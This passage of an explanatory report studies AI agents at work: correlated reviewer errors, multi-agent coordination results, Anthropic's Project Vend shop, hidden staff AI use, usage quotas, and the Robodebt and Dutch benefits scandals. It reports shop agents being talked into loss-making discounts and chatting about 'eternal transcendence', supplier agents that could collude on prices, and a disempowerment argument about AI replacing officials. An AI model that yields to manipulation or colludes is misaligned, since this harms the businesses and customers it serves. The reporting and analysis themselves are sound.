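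That score, like the whole ranking, reflects the penalties in the simulation. A simulation can show what follows if handovers lose information at a certain rate, but not what the rate is in a real accounts office. The adaptive form also had an advantage by design, since its structure could change to suit each task's costs. Liu presents the exercise as a way to develop the theory, not as an estimate of how agents perform in general.

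The real runs partly contradict the simulation. The adaptive form was 89% more efficient than a single agent in the simulation but 34% less efficient with real commercial models. A single agent succeeded in all 12 runs, so the other forms added little except cost. The shared record scored slightly higher on quality, 94 against 92. Twelve runs are too few to rely on, and the models were small. In a separate test with one small open-source model, changing the prompt style moved a single agent's efficiency between 17 and 63, a wider range than the gap between any two forms in the open-source runs.

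Neither part of the study included people. Liu proposes an "interface organization" to bring them in, which specifies what agents may pass into people's work, what evidence must come with it, and where a person has to decide. The proposal is sensible, but the study did not test it.

### Why a second agent is not a second opinion

Companies often add a reviewing agent because two checks seem obviously safer than one. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they fail on the same cases, both miss it 10% of the time, and the second checker has added nothing. In general, two checkers that each miss a share p of errors jointly miss

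p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for checkers that always fail together. At a correlation of 0.3, 37 of every 1,000 faulty invoices get past both, compared with 10 if the checkers were independent.

Each additional checker of the same kind helps less than the last, because the errors that survive the first few checks are disproportionately ones that this kind of checker tends to miss (Han, 2026, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*). In Han's example, half the answers are initially wrong, each check catches 70% of errors, and the correlation between checks is 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of the accepted answers are right. If the checks were independent, the figure would be 99.8%, so assuming independence underestimates the failure rate about twentyfold.

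Some errors may be invisible to every checker of a given kind. If one error in ten is invisible in this example, accuracy can never rise above 91%, however many checks the company pays for. These calculations assume that checkers never reject a correct answer. Han shows that if they sometimes do, extra checks can eventually make the accepted answers worse.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. Using the two best models therefore doesn't guarantee two independent opinions.

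A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, but a vote can't identify which model is right.

A model other than the one that wrote the work can be useful as a reviewer. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code and tutorials, that a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the improvement may have come from that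 model being a better reviewer. A cheap model from a third developer was no better than the original one. Song acknowledges that some records of the same-model reviews are unverified.

Giving the reviewing agent different evidence may matter more than using a different model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that an agent reviewing code without a specification can only check the code against itself, not against what it was meant to do. An agent that reviews invoices has the same problem unless it looks up the delivery record itself.

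### When dividing the work helps

Early work on groups of agents often assumed that a group would do better than one agent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, identified 14 kinds of failure in such groups. This list can help a company repair a group, but not decide whether one agent would have done the job better.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. Groups and single agents had the same total computing power, so larger groups had less per member. On financial analysis, a coordinator with several workers had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because the workers could look through different sources at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of group did worse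 than a single agent, which scored 56.8%. A group with a coordinator scored 28.2%, and a group whose members worked without communicating scored 17.0%.

The records of the Minecraft runs show how the groups wasted effort. One agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone and craft the wall. A coordinated group had one agent look up the recipe, another craft the wall, and a third check an inventory that all of them could already see.

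Groups also tended to do worse than one agent when the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern still holds, the case for groups has weakened since 2025, because better models let one agent succeed at more tasks. But the study's statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the threshold is a rule of thumb. A company can cheaply check whether it needs a group by first running one agent on the same work.

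Agents that share the work also have to make their parts fit together. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents one new feature each for the same program and let them message each other. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. Messages took up as much as a fifth of the agents' steps. They reduced overlapping edits but did not raise the success rate, because agents would agree on who edited which lines without settling what the code should do. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

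Newer results are less discouraging. *Relic* (2026) reports results on 47 tasks from the same benchmark. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair organised by the Relic system solved 28. Much of the ordinary pair's loss evidently came from how its agents worked together. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning in simulated physical environments, found that the performance of strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable as groups grew from two to four agents, while that of weaker models declined more.

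### Two people, two agents and one file

In these experiments, one person or program hands out all the work, but in an office two managers may each instruct an agent without knowing about the other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation in software. For instance, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants the option to sort it in reverse. One piece of code can do both, but two agents may each rewrite the same line and leave out the other's request.

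The table gives the share of cases in which the final program satisfied both people, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model.

| Arrangement | Requests that compete for the same code | Requests whose results must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents work one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
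| Each knows that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| They can also exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| They can exchange messages, and each has the other's request | 56% | 83% |

A message channel alone helped little, but agents that also had each other's exact request performed nearly as well as the single agent. Taking turns also recovered most of the lost performance, and used about as much computation as working simultaneously. Turn-taking becomes impractical with a hundred agents, since 99 have to wait, but many office documents have only two or three editors.

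Testing each agent's work separately would have missed much of the problem, because both halves passed their own tests in 58% of the failures where requests competed for the same code. Some pairs agreed on a correct joint design and still failed, in some cases because each agent left the merging to the other. When the second agent could see the history of the first one's edits, it overwrote the first one's work in 30% of handovers instead of 15%, often because it treated the earlier edits as mistakes.

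Mediratta and colleagues deliberately paired requests that affect each other, so these percentages don't show how often clashes occur in ordinary work. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) constructed tasks in which one change altered something the other relied on, and the combined code failed in 97% of runs. They found only one such failure in 834 runs when they had agents redo pairs of real changes from the history of Django, a widely used web framework.

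The true rate for parallel work probably lies between the two. The real changes had already passed human review, which may have removed the clashes. Xia and colleagues had also left out pairs that edited the same lines in conflicting ways. They suggest recording what parallel agents produce before anyone reviews it. On the constructed tasks, a short, accurate message about the other change prevented 82% of the failures, but the researchers wrote it from a finished change, and agents working in parallel wouldn't have one to work from.

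Offices seldom have tests that run on the combined result of several agents' work. Suppose the sales manager's agent changes a customer's payment terms from 30 days to 60, while the finance manager's agent adds a late fee after 30 days on another page of the same contract. Each edit looks fine to the manager who asked for it. Somebody has to read the whole contract after both edits, or the managers have to compare their requests before the agents start.

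### A shop run by agents

Anthropic has tried a group of agents on a real but very small business. In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had just one agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. It lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

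Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for its stock. A procedure for new products also required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its quoted prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both were more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the procedures among the most effective changes.

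The shop also gained a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was needed for financial decisions. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale instead of part of it, as a discount would. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

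Anthropic concluded that the manager had not helped much and may have done harm. The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. The plan stopped when a member of staff, who happened to know that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, told them about it.

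A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear division of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. The two agents had different products and tools, so they had little to hand over to each other.

Project Vend was a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment. The models, tools, instructions and number of agents all changed during the second phase, and employees also grew tired of pressing the shop for discounts, so nobody can say how much the procedures alone contributed. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and helped the agents out of awkward situations. The models are also more than a year old. Even so, the project is a rare public record of agents managing other agents in a real workplace. The benefit seems to have come more from the checklist than from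 the hierarchy.

### Agents from different organisations

Anthropic could rewrite the instructions of every agent in its shop, but a company whose purchasing agent deals with a supplier's agent can change only its own agent's instructions.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, builds a framework around this difference. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent, as with an insurer's internal claims process. Under *federated governance*, several organisations share an environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. At each step, more of the necessary controls are outside the company's reach. The framework analyses possible failures and doesn't measure how often they happen,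 but a company can use it to work out who would have to act for each control it relies on.

Dealings between two companies' agents can go wrong even when both agents are honest and working properly. Suppose a company uses 100 boxes of paper a week, and its supplier can make 100 boxes a week for this customer. Each company's agent follows a sensible rule. The purchasing agent keeps enough paper in stock or on order to cover the supplier's quoted delivery time plus two weeks. The supplier's agent quotes a delivery time that reflects the orders already waiting.

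Suppose a machine breaks, and the supplier's agent raises its quoted delivery time from two weeks to four. The purchasing agent needs to cover two more weeks, so it orders an extra 200 boxes. Those boxes will take two weeks to make, so the supplier's agent raises the quote to six weeks, and the purchasing agent orders another 200. Each round adds 200 boxes and two weeks. If the agents update once an hour, after ten hours the company has ordered 2,000 extra boxes, or 20 weeks' supply, and the quoted delivery time is 24 weeks.

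Neither organisation wants this. The supplier may rent a second machine to clear the backlog. As the backlog shrinks, so does the quoted delivery time, and the purchasing agent stops ordering because it has far too much paper. The company must find somewhere to store it, and the supplier is paying for a machine that it doesn't need. Yet every order was within the purchasing agent's rule and every quote was accurate, so an auditor who examined either side's log alone would find no violation. (Two people could make the same mistake, but they would probably place orders weekly, and one of them would ring the other well before the tenth order.)

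In Liu's terms, the handover lost information. The purchasing agent can't tell from "six weeks" whether the delay comes from a broken machine or from its own last order. If the supplier's agent gave the reason with each quote, the purchasing agent could leave out the part of the delay that its own orders had caused. The buyer can't make the supplier's agent do this, but under federated governance, a purchasing platform could require it of every seller.

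The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) would class the paper order as *miscoordination*, in which agents have compatible goals but fail to coordinate their actions. It distinguishes this from *conflict*, where the agents' goals differ, and *collusion*, where agents cooperate in a way nobody wants. In purchasing, two agents in conflict might each hold out for a better price until the deal collapses. Competing suppliers' agents might collude by learning to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Better information would help with the paper order, but it could make collusion easier, because suppliers' agents that see each other's prices can match them more quickly.

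The buyer can still protect itself without the supplier's help by capping the total quantity on order, which would have stopped the purchases. As with payments, a limit on each order isn't enough. The company could set the cap at eight weeks' use, for example, and send anything beyond that to a person, who should have the supplier's phone number.

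## Why do staff work around official AI systems?

A company can set limits only for the AI tools it knows about, and many employees use others. Security staff call unapproved use "shadow AI". *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. They more often used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). In the same study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

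Glean, which sells AI software for workplaces, published a survey with similar results. For *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time computer workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Among workers in general, 38% use unapproved tools, 37% use approved tools in ways that break the rules, and 32% hide their use. Among "high AI achievers", people who say AI has improved both their productivity and the quality of their work, 36% hide how much AI helps them and 54% use unapproved tools, break the rules on approved ones, or both. Because the 54% combines two kinds of rule-breaking, it can't be compared directly with the 38%. All of these figures are self-reported, and Glean benefits if companies conclude that their current tools are inadequate.

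### Who keeps the saved hours

Suppose a clerk finds an AI tool that cuts a weekly five-hour job to one hour. If she tells her manager, she will probably get four hours of other work for the same pay, and someone may ask whether the office needs so many clerks. If she keeps quiet, she has four free hours. The company would gain far more if she told it, because ten other clerks could copy the method, but she would get none of that gain. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*: people hide what they can do when they expect their employer to raise the target. Her pessimism is reasonable, since few of the gains that companies described in *Working with AI* went to employees.

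*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had published. One software developer finished a job in 16 minutes, told the employer nothing, and used the rest of the day to extend a weekend. Developers on that team shared their methods freely with each other but hid them from management. Consultants on fixed-price contracts told their peers, but not their clients, about the time they saved.

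In interviews where the effort behind a piece of work was an issue, 82% of people hid that effort or let AI obscure it, and under 6% resisted doing so. They were much more careful about whether they could stand behind the result, for example by checking citations. The percentages are rough because an AI model did most of the classification and the 82% includes people who simply used AI without mentioning it. Claude conducted the 10- to 15-minute interviews with people recruited through crowdworking sites.

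Hidden time savings also mislead anyone who wants to redesign the process. The developer's employer presumably still has the job recorded as taking a day.

### The price of admitting it

Employees who don't mind extra work may still worry that using AI will make them look lazy. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments on this with more than 4,400 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the designs. In one experiment, 497 people imagined using generative AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to find them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to reveal which tool they had used. In another, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a person, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent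 than the others.

The other two experiments suggest that the penalty depends on the evaluator's own AI use and on the job. In the first, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and were paid according to how well their chosen candidate performed. Those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the second, there was no penalty when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI. Participants judged strangers from short descriptions, so the effect may be weaker among colleagues who know each other's work.

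Professional programmers showed the same bias. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, had 1,026 engineers at a technology company evaluate identical code. Engineers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2025), an article on the same project, reports that only 41% of the company's engineers, and 31% of the women among them, had tried its official AI assistant a year after its launch. The penalty may explain part of that gap, but the experiment can't show how much.

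A newer experiment found no penalty. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or its author, although a junior job title lowered both. Nearly 98% of these engineers themselves used AI to write code, so the result fits the earlier study, where the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. However, some participants may have missed the label because it was part of a short message above the code.

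The loss of trust from disclosing AI use probably fades as colleagues start using AI, but it may not vanish. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and trust fell whenever someone disclosed using AI, even among frequent users. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use. Employees therefore have a reason to stay silent about using AI unless they expect to be found out, in which case they are better off disclosing it.

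Fear of the penalty can also make the work worse. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into categories. After each answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could change their answer to match. An HR specialist's scores would influence who got a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

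Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when this was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be next time. Telling both the specialist and the workers that all the workers had strong records did not help. The workers' fear seems well founded, because when Almog let some of them score others, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, although their own bonus depended on choosing an accurate partner.

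This was a half-hour job for strangers, but it suggests a problem with official tools in general. An approved agent usually records who used it and how often, while a private account keeps those records from the employer. An employee who believes managers read the logs has a reason to prefer the private account, even if the official agent is just as good.

### When the company counts use

Some companies have tried to overcome this reluctance by requiring staff to use AI. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a Chinese medical-device company that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required each employee to make 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine of about 2% of monthly pay for repeated failures.

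By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant at least once, while the other 41% had apparently ignored the requirement despite the fine. But many of those who complied were filling a quota. In July, headquarters halved the target after staff complained that it took too much time.

| Behaviour of employees who used the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
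| Exceeded the target by more than a tenth | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Headquarters announced a lower target in a memo that only some branches treated as binding. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 still enforced the old target in December. Gong and colleagues used these differences to estimate that the lower target cut use by about 29 queries per employee a month. Of those, 26 were repeated or off-task, and the number of useful queries hardly changed.

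Monthly sales per salesperson also rose by 7%, which seems more than the time saved can explain, since 29 queries at two minutes each take about an hour a month. The end-of-month rush to meet the quota may have interrupted salespeople when they were trying to close deals. The 7% estimate comes from only eight branches, and the evidence on the queries is much stronger. It suggests that a target can get people to try a tool, but that a high target then mainly produces junk queries.

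American technology companies had similar trouble with *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI providers count to measure and charge for use. Hinds and colleagues describe a leaderboard at Meta that ranked employees by tokens until early 2026. The leader averaged 281 billion a month, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped its own leaderboard. In October, Amazon warned engineers against treating token use as a performance target (Tech Times UK, *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring*, 2026). These companies have not published what the extra tokens produced. A tight cap also carries a risk, because an employee who runs out of official tokens can open a private account.

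### Five minutes saved, fifteen spent

Staff who use AI to finish sooner may leave the rest of the work to whoever receives it. Rachelle Rathbone, who writes for the software company Atlassian, gives the example of a programmer who saves five minutes by having AI describe a change to the code. Each reviewer then spends 15 minutes working out what matters. With three reviewers, the team loses 45 minutes to save five, but the programmer sees only the time saved.

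Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month per employee, and at $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people they managed and 16% from managers.

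The cost estimate greatly overstates the cost that AI adds. AB magazine, an accountancy publication, quotes one of BetterUp's staff as saying that the two hours are only about 20 minutes more than the recipient would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. The $9 million figure matches a loss of $186 a month for each of 40% of employees. A sixth of that loss would be about $31 a month for each of them, or $1.5 million a year for the company. This lower estimate still relies on recipients' memories and ignores any time the senders saved. BetterUp also sells training that it recommends as a remedy.

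Later surveys confirm that the complaint is common but don't give a better estimate of its cost. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. One was especially annoyed by colleagues who label a document as AI-generated and ask the reader to check it, so disclosure alone doesn't solve this problem. In Glean's survey, 77% of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, though some of that work may have been their own. The survey also found that 41% sometimes delivered work they couldn't explain.

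This can also harm the sender later. Van Nuenen and colleagues quote the owner of a small handyman business who realised that the business's graphic designer was just passing requests to an AI. The owner didn't confront her, but started writing instructions as if for the AI and wondered whether to stop using her and go to the AI directly.

### A breach and a complaint

Security teams have good reason to treat unapproved AI as a breach. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded source code to a public chatbot. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a 2025 IBM study in which one in five organisations had suffered a breach due to shadow AI. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average, although they may have been careless about security in other ways.

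Most of these figures concern chatbots, and an unapproved agent can do more damage. If a clerk connects a private agent to her work mailbox and the supplier file, it acts with her full permissions. The company can't set its spending limits or switch it off, and its actions appear in the records as hers. A fraudulent email about a supplier's new bank details could then bypass the controls on the official agent.

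A workaround can also show what the official process lacks. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of those admitted using it secretly. One said the choice was to use AI behind the scenes or risk being slower. A ban that applied to everyone was therefore harder on employees who depended on AI to keep up, and those who broke it were unlikely to tell their employers about the problem.

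A workaround can be both a security risk and evidence of a fault in the official system. Suppose a clerk pastes delivery notes into a private chatbot because the official agent can't read scanned documents. She has exposed suppliers' data, but she has also found out why invoices are piling up. If the company only disciplines her, other clerks will hide the problem better, but sympathy alone won't stop the data leaking. The company needs to block the private chatbot and fix the scanning at about the same time, because clerks still have to pay invoices in the meantime.

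### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

A good approved tool may be necessary to stop staff using unapproved ones, but it may not be enough. In Glean's survey, 53% of workers said their AI systems couldn't reach critical information they needed, which would explain some of the unapproved use. But the medical-device company's assistant could search internal records and reportedly cut the preparation for a hospital visit from about 50 minutes to 10, and hardly anyone tried it until the company made it compulsory. Nobody appears to have tested whether improving an official tool reduces the use of private ones, though a company could do so by adding a missing function in some departments before others.

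Almog's experiment suggests that employers should not show records of AI use to the people who decide on pay and promotion, though security staff would still need the logs. Letting colleagues see AI use may have different effects. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found, in an experiment with hypothetical scenarios, that using AI made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help, but not when they used it in a shared workspace that colleagues could see. Van Nuenen and colleagues doubt that a general duty to disclose AI use would achieve much. They want employers to specify which parts of the work a person must do and who is entitled to check.

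The most direct remedy for the clerk's problem would be an agreement on who keeps the saved time. She might keep two of her four hours for a year, as leave or training, with a promise that nobody will lose their job because of time savings that staff reveal. The company would get the other two hours and a method to teach everyone else. But she has to believe the promise, and a new manager could break it. The argument for this remedy is sound, but no trial has tested it. Alibaba's pay rules for rescued chats show only that companies can easily overlook such incentives.

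The evidence for staff participation is a little better. At the medical-device company, headquarters lowered the target because branches passed on complaints. It had not looked at what employees were typing, and the number of queries would have looked healthy, so it learned from the complaints what it could not have learned from the count. However, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of lowering the target, not of listening to staff. The Haighmoor miners, who proposed their own staffing, are a more encouraging example, though an old one.

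Collective agreements can make such promises harder to break. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect, have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. That includes many official AI tools. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to let a works council stop employees from using ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. The law therefore gave employees more say over official tools than over private accounts.

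American screenwriters won more specific terms after their 2023 strike. Studios could not require a writer to use AI, and had to disclose when material they gave writers was AI-generated. A writer could choose to use AI with the studio's consent. There is no good evidence on whether such rules reduce hidden AI use. Comparing similar German firms with and without works councils would be a first test.

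Junior staff need a different kind of protection, because agents are taking over the routine tasks they used to learn from. Anthropic had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library, with or without AI assistance. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that the AI group was not significantly faster but scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, according to the trade site PPC Land. The group without AI had run into three times as many errors during the task, which presumably gave them practice. This is worrying for any company that expects today's juniors to review agents' work later.

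How the engineers used AI also seemed to matter. Those who asked it questions generally did better than those who only had it write code, but the engineers chose their own approach, and only two used the most successful one. The trial also covered a single short task, so it can't show what happens over years.

AI can also remove a junior's contact with senior colleagues. A medical student told Anthropic's interviewer that they had asked an AI questions they were too nervous to ask a senior doctor. The student avoids embarrassment, but the doctor doesn't find out what the student still needs to learn.

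Protected practice would mean reserving some work for juniors to do without an agent and having a senior colleague review it afterwards. No workplace trial has tested this, but it needn't cost much. An accounts office could have each trainee process ten invoices a week by hand before seeing the agent's version, then discuss every difference with the supervisor. If the office chose the invoices at random, the exercise would also help it measure the agent's error rate.

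## How have medicine and public services tested and supervised automated decisions?

A company bears most of the loss when its agent pays the wrong supplier, but when a benefits office wrongly stops a family's income, the loss falls on the family, which can't switch to another provider. Public bodies therefore owe people a fair procedure as well as a correct result. In most democracies, an office that decides against someone must give reasons, let the person respond (lawyers call this a hearing, though it may be only a letter), and allow an appeal to somebody who didn't make the decision.

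These duties also help to find errors. A claimant who reads that the office has counted wages from a job she left in March can send proof that she left. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 6% wrong, but explains its decisions well enough that half of the 600 people affected get them corrected, leaving 300 wrong. A faster automated system might get only 4% wrong, but if its letters explain so little that only one in ten of the 400 people affected gets a correction, 360 wrong decisions remain. A ministry that measured only speed and first-time accuracy would choose the automated system.

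Medicine relies more on licensed professionals, who are accountable for the treatment they give, and on testing new methods before using them on many patients. Two public-sector scandals, both involving older automated systems rather than AI agents, show what can happen without such testing.

### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received benefits since the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

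A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging the earnings over the year gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person correctly reported earning nothing. The system would then calculate that the office had overpaid them.

Officials had used the same tax data for years, but only as a reason to investigate. They could get payslips from an employer before deciding whether someone owed money. Robodebt removed that check. Recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and if they didn't, the scheme treated their averaged income as proof of a debt.

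Officials had been reviewing about 20,000 mismatched files a year, and by late 2016 the new system was sending about that many notices a week. According to an extract from the official inquiry's report quoted by Self-Employed Australia, the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the real overpayments. The department was therefore applying a weaker check to files that were less likely to contain a debt, which made false accusations more likely.

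People inside government objected to robodebt from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director, Tenille Collins, who was uneasy in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director agreed but felt under time pressure to move it forward. In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the inquiry found no evidence that the department developing the scheme received this advice at the time.

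Later objections did reach that department. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that Mark Gladman, the department's deputy general counsel for the area, raised concerns in 2017, but no action followed. Also in 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the rulings helped only the people who had appealed.

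The New Daily's *Senior official admits ‘flawed assumptions’ underpinned robodebt* (2023) gives one reason the department's internal reviews were of so little use. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran them in 2017, agreed that averaging could give wrong figures, but said there was a view in the department that it could rely on tax office data. The annual totals may well have been reliable, but they couldn't show what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight.

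According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. In 2021 a federal judge approving a settlement said the scheme had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

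### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. For much of the 2010s it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far more back than they could owe. A parent who couldn't prove that they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share might have to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

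From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials reviewed the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. It also found that officials were not told why an application had scored highly, which meant they reviewed it without knowing what to look for.

There was no check on whether the demand was proportionate to the mistake. Parents also lost much of their chance to respond, because the office often stopped payments before it had finished investigating and asked for more documents without saying which ones were missing.

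In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers set the advice aside, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. Later in 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of more than 200 families, but could only make recommendations. Many parents appealed, but until October 2019 the country's highest court for such cases accepted the office's view that the law required full repayment. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to the injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

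A right of appeal was therefore not enough in either country. In Australia the rulings had no effect beyond the individual case, and in the Netherlands the court applied the same harsh rule as the office.

### Officials who refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that citizens would have less influence over government if agents replaced officials like Palmen and Gladman. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and staff, and that a government that could run on AI would need less of their cooperation.

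*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to unlawful orders. A leader who wants to break the law usually needs other people's help, and some may refuse, resign or tell a journalist. An agent that obeys whoever instructs it removes this obstacle. The paper proposes designing agents to refuse seriously illegal actions even when the person in charge orders them.

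One counterargument is that officials also make mistakes and discriminate. Dutch officials ran the reviews that treated foreign parents as suspects, and most of the Australians working on Robodebt continued to do so. In both countries, human involvement failed as a safeguard for years. Officials who object can also harm their careers, whereas an AI agent has no career to protect.

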